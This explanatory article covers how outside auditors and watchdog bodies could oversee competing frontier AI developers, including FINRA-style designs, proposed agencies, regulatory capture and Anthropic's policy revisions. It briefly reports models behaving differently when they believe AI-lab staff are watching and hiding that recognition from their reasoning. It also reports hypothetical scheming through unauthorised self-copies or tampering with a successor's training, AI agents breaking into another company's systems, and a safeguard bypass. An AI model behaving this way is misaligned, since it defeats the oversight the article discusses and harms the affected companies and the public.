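# Third-party auditors and watchdog bodies for competing AI developers: how they could monitor, recruit and sanction firms

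## What an outside watchdog over AI developers does

A watchdog body sets or adopts shared rules for several firms, arranges audits and acts on the results. In artificial intelligence (AI), these firms are mainly the frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that build models at or near the highest capability of the day. They compete for the same customers, engineers and investors, and they have made public promises about safety, such as testing new models for dangerous abilities. A watchdog lets outsiders find out whether the companies keep those promises, and it penalises companies that break them.

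Other industries have long had outside watchdogs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. Miles Brundage, the lead author, had spent seven years at OpenAI. He concluded from the job that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts, and that "they kind of write their own rules" (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*).

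### First, second and third parties

A first-party check is one that a company carries out on itself, such as a developer testing its own model and publishing the scores. The company has the advantage of being able to see everything, but it also wants to release the model. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a launch date. They also describe a milder problem, groupthink, in which people in a close team stop voicing doubts.

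A second-party check is done by someone on the other side of a deal, such as a bank that tries out a model for a month before buying it. The bank wants to know whether the model suits its own needs, and it has no duty to tell anyone else what it finds.

A third-party auditor is independent of both the developer and its customers. It checks the developer against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. To do this well, it also needs access to information that isn't public. An academic who tests a chatbot through its public website is independent, but she can't see the unreleased version that the company's engineers are using. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessment of AI similarly relies on public information and public products. Developers could publish more, but some details should stay secret, such as how to get round a safeguard against weapons advice, and others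 mean little to non-specialists. Financial auditors deal with this problem by reading a company's confidential books and publishing only an opinion on them, and the proposal would have AI auditors do much the same.

In practice, it can be hard to tell an auditor from a hired specialist. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside research groups, and one of them, Goodfire, will analyse models during training to help with debugging. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it finds. Goodfire's role seems closer to that of a hired specialist than an auditor.

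### Audits, evaluations, certificates and scorecards

People use "audit" loosely for almost any outside look at an AI system, but Brundage and colleagues distinguish audits from evaluations and verifications. In their terms, an evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. A verification determines whether one specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and uses this evidence to give assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards.

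An audit must reach a conclusion, whereas a model evaluation can stop at a measurement, such as a model completing 40 of 100 hacking exercises. Whether that result is acceptable depends on a limit written down beforehand and on what the company promised to do if a model exceeded it. These written requirements are the audit criteria. Auditors also look well beyond the model. A developer might keep a model with excellent scores on a badly guarded server, or have a release committee that never meets, and no test of the model would reveal either problem.

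Measurements can also mislead. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who they believed they were talking to. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models adapted their behaviour and tended to answer more cautiously when they believed the person worked at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but the behaviour has become harder to catch because newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person, as older ones sometimes did. Auditors who simply copy test scores into their reports will repeat any distortion this causes.

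Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At AAL-1, which they consider the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter. They concede that nobody can yet carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit.

Certification goes a step further than an audit, because the certifier formally states that a product or organisation meets a named standard, usually for a fixed period. Brundage's example, in Kahn's article, is a vacuum cleaner, whose buyer needn't think about the battery because independent laboratories have tested it against safety standards. This works well for batteries because they stay the same after they leave the factory, but AI models keep changing. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's findings may become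 misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. More basically, a certificate needs a settled standard, and in September 2026 Krywko reported that none existed for what a rigorous AI audit involves.

A public scorecard is the cheapest of these tools. Its makers grade several companies side by side, typically from published documents, so they don't need anyone's permission and can cover a firm that refuses all cooperation. But they can't distinguish a firm with poor safety practices from one that has good practices and keeps them secret.

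### The four jobs

A watchdog may write rules, check whether firms follow them, publish the results and punish breaches. To see what each job adds, suppose a developer promises to test every new model before its own staff start using it.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, often long before a release. A model with goals its makers didn't intend might run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor. Testing just before the public launch would come too late to prevent this.

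**Writing rules.** Nobody could say for certain that the developer had broken its promise to test new models before staff use them. It is unclear whether a single afternoon of trials counts as testing, whether a retrained version of last month's model is "new", or whether staff are "using" a model if twelve engineers try it out. A rule-writer settles this by specifying which tests the developer must run and on which version, and by requiring a signed report before anyone outside the testing team gets access. Outsiders then know what the company must do, but not whether it has done it.

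To check a company's testing, an auditor reads the test report, compares its date with the access logs and talks to the engineers. The logs might show that forty people had the model for nine days before the tests finished. Telling management privately may be enough if this was an honest mistake. If management had approved the early access, it learns nothing new from a private report.

Once the watchdog publishes its finding, customers can ask for better terms, insurers can raise premiums and lawmakers can ask questions. But a competitor that waited for its own tests also learns that it was the only one that did, and may not wait next time. Publication can therefore weaken a rule as well as support it if the firm that broke it faces no consequences.

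**Punishing.** A fine, a suspension from the scheme or a forced delay can outweigh what a firm gained from those nine days. It also shows a competitor that waited that it wasn't foolish to do so. But a penalty depends on the other three jobs. Without a clear rule and a documented breach, it looks like harassment, and the company's lawyers will call it that.

One organisation can do all four jobs, or several can divide them. In AI, checking has developed faster than rule-writing. When researchers criticised the terms of OpenAI's November agreements, the company replied that no standards yet exist for evaluators who work inside a developer, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). That was a fair point, but it also means that OpenAI had a large say in the terms of its own evaluation.

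### Why competitors are a special case

Suppose the tests in the example take three weeks, and only one of two developers runs them. The careful firm loses three weeks to its rival. Its tests lower the chance of a serious accident and increase public trust in AI generally, but everyone shares those benefits, including the rival, which lost no time. Benefiting from others' restraint without sharing the burden is called free-riding. Each firm only has to suspect that the other will skip the tests for this to happen, even if neither is reckless.

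A company that makes faulty kettles pays for most of the damage through returns and lawsuits. But much of the harm from a powerful AI model could fall on people who never bought anything from the developer, so the developer's own losses are a poor guide to how careful it should be.

Audits take money and time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing only willing firms would give those that opt out an advantage over responsible developers and leave the public exposed to the least safe firms. They also warn that if outsiders can't tell a well-tested model from a barely tested one, a careless firm can advertise the same safety while spending less. A shared watchdog is meant to remove both advantages by holding every firm to the same rule and giving each firm evidence that the others are following it. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes the aim as trust that competitors will follow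 common standards, "so no one can get ahead by cutting corners."

Caution has some commercial benefits. An audit can catch a fault before it causes an expensive incident, and a developer that passes one may find it easier to win government contracts or buy insurance. If customers paid enough for proof of safety, developers would seek audits voluntarily and free-riding would be a minor problem. In January 2026, Brundage was still telling Kahn only that buyers, insurers and investors might come to demand such proof.

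### The main outside evaluators

Five organisations come up again and again in this field, and none of them is a watchdog in the full sense.

- METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and how well developers keep them under control.
- Apollo Research specialises in scheming, which Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals.
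- Transluce, the lab behind the experiment on who a model thinks it is talking to, studies how models behave and how well existing tests capture that behaviour. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, leads it.
- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding problems that developers then fixed.
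- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is the think tank that Brundage launched in January 2026. It works on standards and policy for audits, and plans some pilot audits, but it doesn't intend to become a large auditing firm. At its launch it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, meant to pay for 14 staff over two years.

### How outside checking became a central demand in 2026

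At the start of the year the demand for outside oversight came mostly from researchers, and by the autumn company heads and governments had taken it up. On 6 July the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 (Carson, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*), which requires the largest developers to undergo independent audits every year. The same month OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated, spending six days on site in all. On 9 September California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate who may audit AI but don't require any developer to obtain an audit (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). Three days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic,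 published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies so that others could verify the slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*) was glad that it was happening at all and thought the assessors credible, but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

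As of 4 December 2026, several partial arrangements exist, but no single body has authority over all frontier developers. OpenAI's assessors work under separate contracts with different terms. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that the company often approves the individual assessors and can choose which staff they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The signatories of the White House Accord, all American, agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026), but the accord is nonbinding. The Illinois law is binding and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Fox 32 Chicago, *New Illinois laws in 2027*), but it is only one state's law. California's compulsory register of AI auditors has a statutory start date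 of 2029. An executive order of 18 September has since brought some of the deadlines in the two laws forward by about a year. In the European Union, a code of practice under the AI Act calls on developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing. Kahn reads the Act itself as not explicitly calling for audits of how the companies run their own evaluations.

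## Deciding who runs the watchdog

An outside watchdog for frontier AI developers could be run by the government, by the industry, or by both together. Proposed designs differ in who writes the rules, who pays, who can compel a firm to obey, and who can overrule the watchdog when it gets something wrong.

The simplest design is a government agency. Congress has given the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, the power to write safety rules for American aircraft and to ground planes. A second option is a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry funds to write and enforce rules for its own members, usually under a government agency's supervision. Without that supervision, it is only an industry body, and members can leave if they dislike a decision. A third option is for a government to license private verifiers, which compete for developers' business and check whether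 developers meet goals the government has set.

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who pays | Who can compel a firm | Who can overrule the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | Officials, within limits set by the legislature | Taxpayers, or firms through fees | The agency, with the force of law | The courts and the legislature |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | The body, subject to an agency's approval | Member firms | The body, if the law makes membership a condition of doing business | The supervising agency, then the courts |
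| Industry body without state oversight | The founding firms, or a board they choose | Member firms | Nobody, beyond what members have agreed by contract | The members, and courts only under general law |
| Licensed private verifiers | Government sets the goals, and verifiers devise the methods | Developers, as customers | Government, if the law obliges developers to hire a verifier | The licensing authority |

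Supervised and unsupervised industry bodies are superficially similar because firms fund them and help write the rules in both cases. This has caused some confusion in AI, where people have used "FINRA for AI" to mean either kind.

### How FINRA is built

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, non-profit corporation that regulates securities brokers in the United States. It took its present form in 2007, but its legal basis is a 1938 amendment to the Securities Exchange Act that let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and police their own members.

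Everything else depends on compulsory membership. The Act requires almost every broker that deals with the public to belong to a registered association in order to trade. FINRA, with more than 3,000 member firms, is the only general one, so a broker it expels can't carry on business outside it.

The members also fund it through fees on trades and yearly charges based on their revenue and number of registered staff. A firm can't leave and stay in business, so it can't threaten to take its money elsewhere.

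FINRA's by-laws require governors from outside the industry to outnumber those from inside. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with small firms choosing three, mid-sized firms one and large firms three. The largest firms therefore can't fill every industry seat, however much they pay in.

After FINRA's staff draft a new rule and its board approves it, FINRA files the text with the SEC, which publishes it for public comment. The SEC then has 45 days, which it can extend to 90, to approve the rule, reject it or open longer proceedings. It must decide whether the rule is consistent with the Act, which forbids any rule that burdens competition more than the Act's purposes require. Some changes, including many to fees, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, though the SEC can suspend them within 60 days. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative, and it hears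 appeals from firms that FINRA has disciplined.

FINRA is self-regulatory only in that the industry funds it, fills part of its board and writes the first draft of its rules. Congress made participation compulsory, and the SEC has the final say. The FINRA model therefore depends on legislation, even though it can seem to avoid it.

### The standards body that Hassabis proposed

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, published a manifesto calling for a US-led standards body to vet frontier models before release. He modelled it on FINRA, according to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026). Hassabis was then running Google's AI efforts, but he gave up that role in August and now chairs Google DeepMind (The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026)).

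The timing of the Hassabis plan was partly due to an episode in June. Amazon researchers had got past a safeguard in Anthropic's new model, Claude Fable 5, and the US commerce secretary put it and its sister model, Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch. Anthropic had to switch both off worldwide overnight. It restored access two weeks later, after a negotiation that by its own account had no rules or protocol. TechCentral describes the plan as the industry's attempt to prevent anything so chaotic from happening again.

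Under the plan, a developer would hand over its model up to 30 days before release. The body would test the model for dangerous abilities in hacking and biology, and for deception and other risks from models that act on their own. Independent technical experts would hold most of the board's seats, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. Developers would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. The rules would cover frontier models from any country, open or closed, and exempt start-ups and academic systems. Constantin adds that the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous.

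Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money because the body would need world-class staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within about a day. Endorsing it was unusual for xAI's Elon Musk, whose company was the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety group.

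The plan differs from FINRA in two important ways. FINRA licenses people and inspects firms, but Hassabis's body would examine a product before its launch, which is closer to how governments approve drugs. And in the voluntary phase, developers would not have to submit their models. Hassabis expects prestige to be part of the incentive, since being tested would mark a lab as important. But a developer whose model was likely to fail would have good reason not to take part. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, pointed out that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee worked because non-compliance carried real penalties. With voluntary compliance, he said, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard."

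A condition of market access would answer Wheeler's objection, at least for companies that want American customers. It would do less about a Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because nobody can recall them. TechCentral notes that Hassabis didn't explain how a US-based body would get Chinese developers to submit models.

The form of oversight also matters if the body is to be "answerable to the US government", a phrase TechCentral takes from Axios. FINRA answers to the government through published filings, public comment and formal decisions. Without similar procedures, the White House could direct the AI body informally, for example by phone.

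### The developers' own Standards Authority

The developers first wanted government oversight, but that plan stalled after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Stan (2026) reports this in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, citing The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which relies on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

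Google, OpenAI and Anthropic carried on without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together on a body based on Hassabis's idea. Nine days later The Information reported that it was tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As Stan describes it, the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody had set out what it could do to a company that broke the rules. As of 28 September it was still a plan, and the working group was considering several well-known people for chief executive.

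The Standards Authority would lack two important features of FINRA: compulsory membership and government supervision. A brokerage can't quit FINRA and keep trading, whereas a founding member of the Authority could presumably resign and release a model within days. The SEC can reject a bad FINRA rule or add a missing one, but no agency would do this for the Authority. If the Authority certified auditors, the companies under inspection would help decide who was fit to inspect them. American courts have also shielded some stock-exchange rules from competition law because the SEC oversees them, and three rivals who agree privately on when to release products can't count on that protection.

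Still, the three companies could start quickly. They know which tests work, and a voluntary body could write standards that a later law adopts. The White House Accord does even less to create a common body. According to CNA, each signatory hires its own auditor and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance by 31 January 2027. Because the reviewers are separate, two companies could interpret the same clause differently and both pass.

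### Amodei's case for an agency

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants government to hold the power. He was less keen in 2023 and 2024 because, he writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, and an early law could easily have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures. By June 2026 he thought the evidence had changed, chiefly because his company's Mythos Preview model had shown what AI could do to cybersecurity.

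Amodei proposes a system modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test each AI model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the release. Amodei would limit this power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

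That last option, in which specialists test and officials decide, gives the state a smaller role than the proposal first seems to. Amodei accepts the old objection, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information they need, and dividing the work this way is one way to deal with it.

In his second essay on slowing the industry, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he calls for legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and a pace of development tied to safety. In June he had asked for power over deployment. He now wants officials to be able to stop a company from training a model too, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports. He would also make a developer wait 60 to 90 days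 before using a much more capable model to help build its successor. States could set stricter rules than the federal law, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for negligence.

Amodei welcomes voluntary agreements such as the White House Accord, but he argues for compulsion because a single company that backs out of its promises is enough to put the public in danger. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his line that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution." This is in slight tension with Anthropic's part in planning the Standards Authority. The two are compatible if the industry body is a stopgap, which the phrase "as a complete solution" allows.

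Critics have attacked the agency from opposite sides. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic, while Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI outright. Mowshowitz supports mandatory audits but doubts they would be effective, because a company could game its risk report. He accuses Anthropic of writing one safety framework to satisfy California law and keeping another for real use.

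The politics may shift in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Their leaders have joined calls for an AI bill, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, says the White House may respond coolly.

### Regulatory markets and California's SB 813

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had already set out the idea of licensed private testers in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures lack the specialist knowledge to turn what the public wants into technical rules, and that an industry that regulates itself doesn't answer to voters.

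They propose that the government choose an outcome, such as a limit on some kind of accident, and license private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. The law would require every developer to buy oversight from one of these regulators. Because developers could choose, the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways of meeting the government's target. The government would monitor the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that fell short.

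California came close to this in early drafts of SB 813. Under a 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury and damage. That defence would have given developers a strong reason to join, but it would also have made the certificate valuable to them whether or not the certification process was rigorous.

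Under the law California enacted in September 2026, the state's Government Operations Agency is to start by convening working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations (Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). The coalition is an advocacy group that testified on the California measures.

These standards and the auditor register under AB 1405 will give California a pool of approved auditors, but the state doesn't require anyone to hire them. Illinois requires annual audits but has no system for approving auditors. Hadfield and Clark's scheme needs one jurisdiction to do both. Virginia's legislature has told a commission to study the licensing of AI auditors, and a bill could follow early in 2027.

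### The charge that the rules would favour large labs

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of seeking this, calling its lobbying a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), Freedom Bunker's sympathetic collection of his remarks, also records his August 2026 attack on the FINRA idea. He called the "self" in self-regulation a fig leaf for a new government regulator, which he said would be a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

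Sacks makes two arguments that don't fit together very well. One is that queues would slow American companies and help China (Fortune, 2026). If so, the leading labs would suffer as much as anyone, and it's odd that they would lobby for the rules. The other, the capture argument, works only if the rules hurt small firms more, which they might. If a review cost $20 million in staff time and security work, a company with tens of billions in revenue would hardly notice, while a challenger might give up.

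The usual reply is to exempt the challengers. Hassabis leaves out start-ups and academic systems, and Amodei's June proposal applies only above a threshold of computing power. Exemptions work for companies far from the frontier, but less well for a company just reaching it, which would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to threaten the incumbents. Whoever sets the computing threshold can also change it, and with it which companies are exempt.

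That is why the complaint from Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, seems sharper. He accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails but questions who gets to write them. FINRA's arrangements partly address this, since it reserves seats for small firms and the SEC must weigh the burden on competition. The Standards Authority's founders haven't announced anything similar.

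Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that Anthropic has kept calling for well-considered regulation even when this brought accusations of regulatory capture. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Outsiders can't determine Amodei's motives, and they don't need to. They can ask whether a rule would cost a small competitor more than it costs Anthropic, and whether someone other than Anthropic can remove it.

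Sacks has a point about the fig leaf, because a body that can keep a model off the market is a regulator whatever its founders call it. But FINRA is a regulator in that sense too, so this is an objection to regulating AI at all. The three developers removed part of what Sacks disliked when they dropped government oversight, but they also made Gomez's complaint harder to answer.

### The charge that an industry-funded body would be lenient

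The National Association of Securities Dealers, which later became FINRA, is a good example of a lenient watchdog. It was responsible for policing dealers on Nasdaq, an American stock market. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that dealers in many of Nasdaq's busiest shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC reported that the association had failed to police the dealers and that they had too much influence over it.

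The SEC then made the association give outsiders at least half the seats on its board and spend another $100 million on surveillance and enforcement over five years. The scandal shows that a long-established industry-funded body can go badly wrong, though it doesn't prove that such bodies are lenient in general. In this case, an agency with power over the body had to step in to fix it. The Standards Authority, as reported, would have no such agency above it.

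An AI watchdog would also have far fewer funders than FINRA. If three companies shared its costs equally, any one of them could remove a third of its budget by leaving, whereas no single brokerage has that much leverage over FINRA.

Hassabis's reason for wanting industry money still holds, since testing frontier models takes highly paid experts and a lot of computing power. But companies can fund a watchdog without controlling it. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority is a regulator created by statute, and the firms it regulates fund it through compulsory fees. A government could collect money from AI developers in the same way and let an independent board spend it.

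Licensed verifiers raise a similar problem, because a developer that can choose its verifier may choose a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to revoke the licences of verifiers whose clients do badly. This would work for frequent harms, such as car accidents, but it's much harder for rare disasters, because a verifier whose clients have gone five years without a catastrophe may be strict or just lucky. The government would have to inspect the verifiers' work directly, as it does with audit firms.

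### Government bodies have their own kinds of capture

Putting an agency in charge doesn't remove the danger either. The FAA, Amodei's favourite example, let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed in 2018 and again in 2019, killing 346 people in total. A congressional committee's 2020 report criticised the conflicts of interest in this arrangement. The FAA had delegated the work partly because Boeing had the engineers. An AI agency would face the same pressure to delegate, and probably more of it, given what AI companies pay.

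Politicians can also capture an agency. After the June shutdown, the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that export controls had become "a standing policy tool" that an administration could turn on any company it found inconvenient. Amodei's limits on the blocking power are meant to guard against this, and a published test protocol would make arbitrary decisions easier to spot. But neither would remove the export-control powers the commerce secretary used in June. The government could still shut down a model that had passed all the watchdog's tests unless Congress narrowed those powers in the same law that created the watchdog.

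## Writing rules that an auditor can test

Auditors judge a developer against written requirements, which someone has to choose. The requirements could come from the developer's own published safety policy or from a common standard for all developers.

Auditing a company against its own policy is quicker because nobody has to negotiate a standard first. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Each policy also fits the firm that wrote it. For example, a company that publishes its model's weights can't cut off a user who misuses the model, so it needs different safeguards from one that runs the model on its own servers.

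But these audits reward vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to have outsiders test every new model and to publish a risk report every six months, while its rival promises only "appropriate" testing. If the first developer publishes a report three days late, its auditor has to record a breach. The rival passes because almost any testing could be called appropriate. A customer who compared the two audits could easily pick the wrong company.

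A common standard avoids this because every company has to answer the same questions. But it takes longer to write and may favor the companies with the most influence over the drafting. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use both, checking each company against its stated policies as well as regulations and the industry's best practices. That seems right, since a company should keep its promises even when they go beyond the standard. But auditors have to rely mainly on the standard, because a company can rewrite its own policy.

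### How Anthropic rewrote its own policy

Anthropic did this in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had used if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). In the 2023 version, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it couldn't introduce the safeguards in time.

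Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic still commits to keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. It also promises a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals. It will grade itself on these goals but doesn't treat them as hard commitments. Many of the more demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the whole industry.

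Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. It will delay if it has a significant lead over all other developers and can't yet make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will wait until it matches them. It later clarified that it may also pause in other cases.

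Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that some future safeguards may be impossible for one company to build alone, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. More powerful models were available by the time laboratory trials finished.

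Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Much of the criticism concerned how Anthropic had presented its earlier promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz thinks the company was right to announce the change before it had to violate the old policy, but says it still broke promises that people had relied on. He cites Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them.

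The policy's wording was always weaker than that. By its second version, it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), though he accepts that it had been easy to get the impression of a binding commitment.

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the update but came to view it more favourably. They think honesty about constraints is better than a promise that nobody will keep, and they value the new risk reports. But they worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency.

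Even if Anthropic's argument about competition is correct, the change shows how little an auditor can do when a company controls the policy it is audited against. If Anthropic had trained a dangerous model in January without the safeguards its policy required, an auditor could have reported a breach, unless the company had invoked the escape clause. By March, the same conduct might not have been a breach. Anthropic can change the policy without the agreement of any outside regulator or auditor. Its chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with the power to appoint directors.

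The threshold for automated AI research has the same problem on a smaller scale. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model couldn't yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced it with a higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year. Anthropic revised the wording in April and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but overall progress stays constant or slows. In the July changelog, Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

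Some of the year's revisions made the policy stricter. Since April, for example, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and has had to approve the reviewers.

Anthropic also commissions a third-party review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers procedures, not outcomes. The reviewer could confirm that a risk report reached the board on time without assessing whether its conclusions were sensible. Anthropic thinks the best long-term arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough.

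### What the European code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a common standard. Independent experts drafted it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of models that could pose systemic risks. The AI Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must meet their duties under the Act either way, and the Commission can fine those that neglect them. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act.

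Each signatory writes a safety framework and sends it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The signatory must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It decides in advance what level of each risk would be unacceptable, tests the model, and sends the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on the market. It must also report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

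The code also calls for qualified, independent outside evaluators to test the model. A company can do without them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and still couldn't appoint anyone suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

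These exceptions are reasonable, since few organisations can do this work and repeating every test on a slightly modified model would waste their time. But in both cases the company itself first judges whether it qualifies. A developer that offers a low fee and an impossible schedule may well attract no suitable evaluator. An auditor would want to see the advertisement, the terms and the replies.

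The code mixes the two approaches. Every signatory has to answer the same questions but sets its own limits for acceptable risk, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions while both following the code. The AI Office receives both reports and can at least ask the companies to explain the difference.

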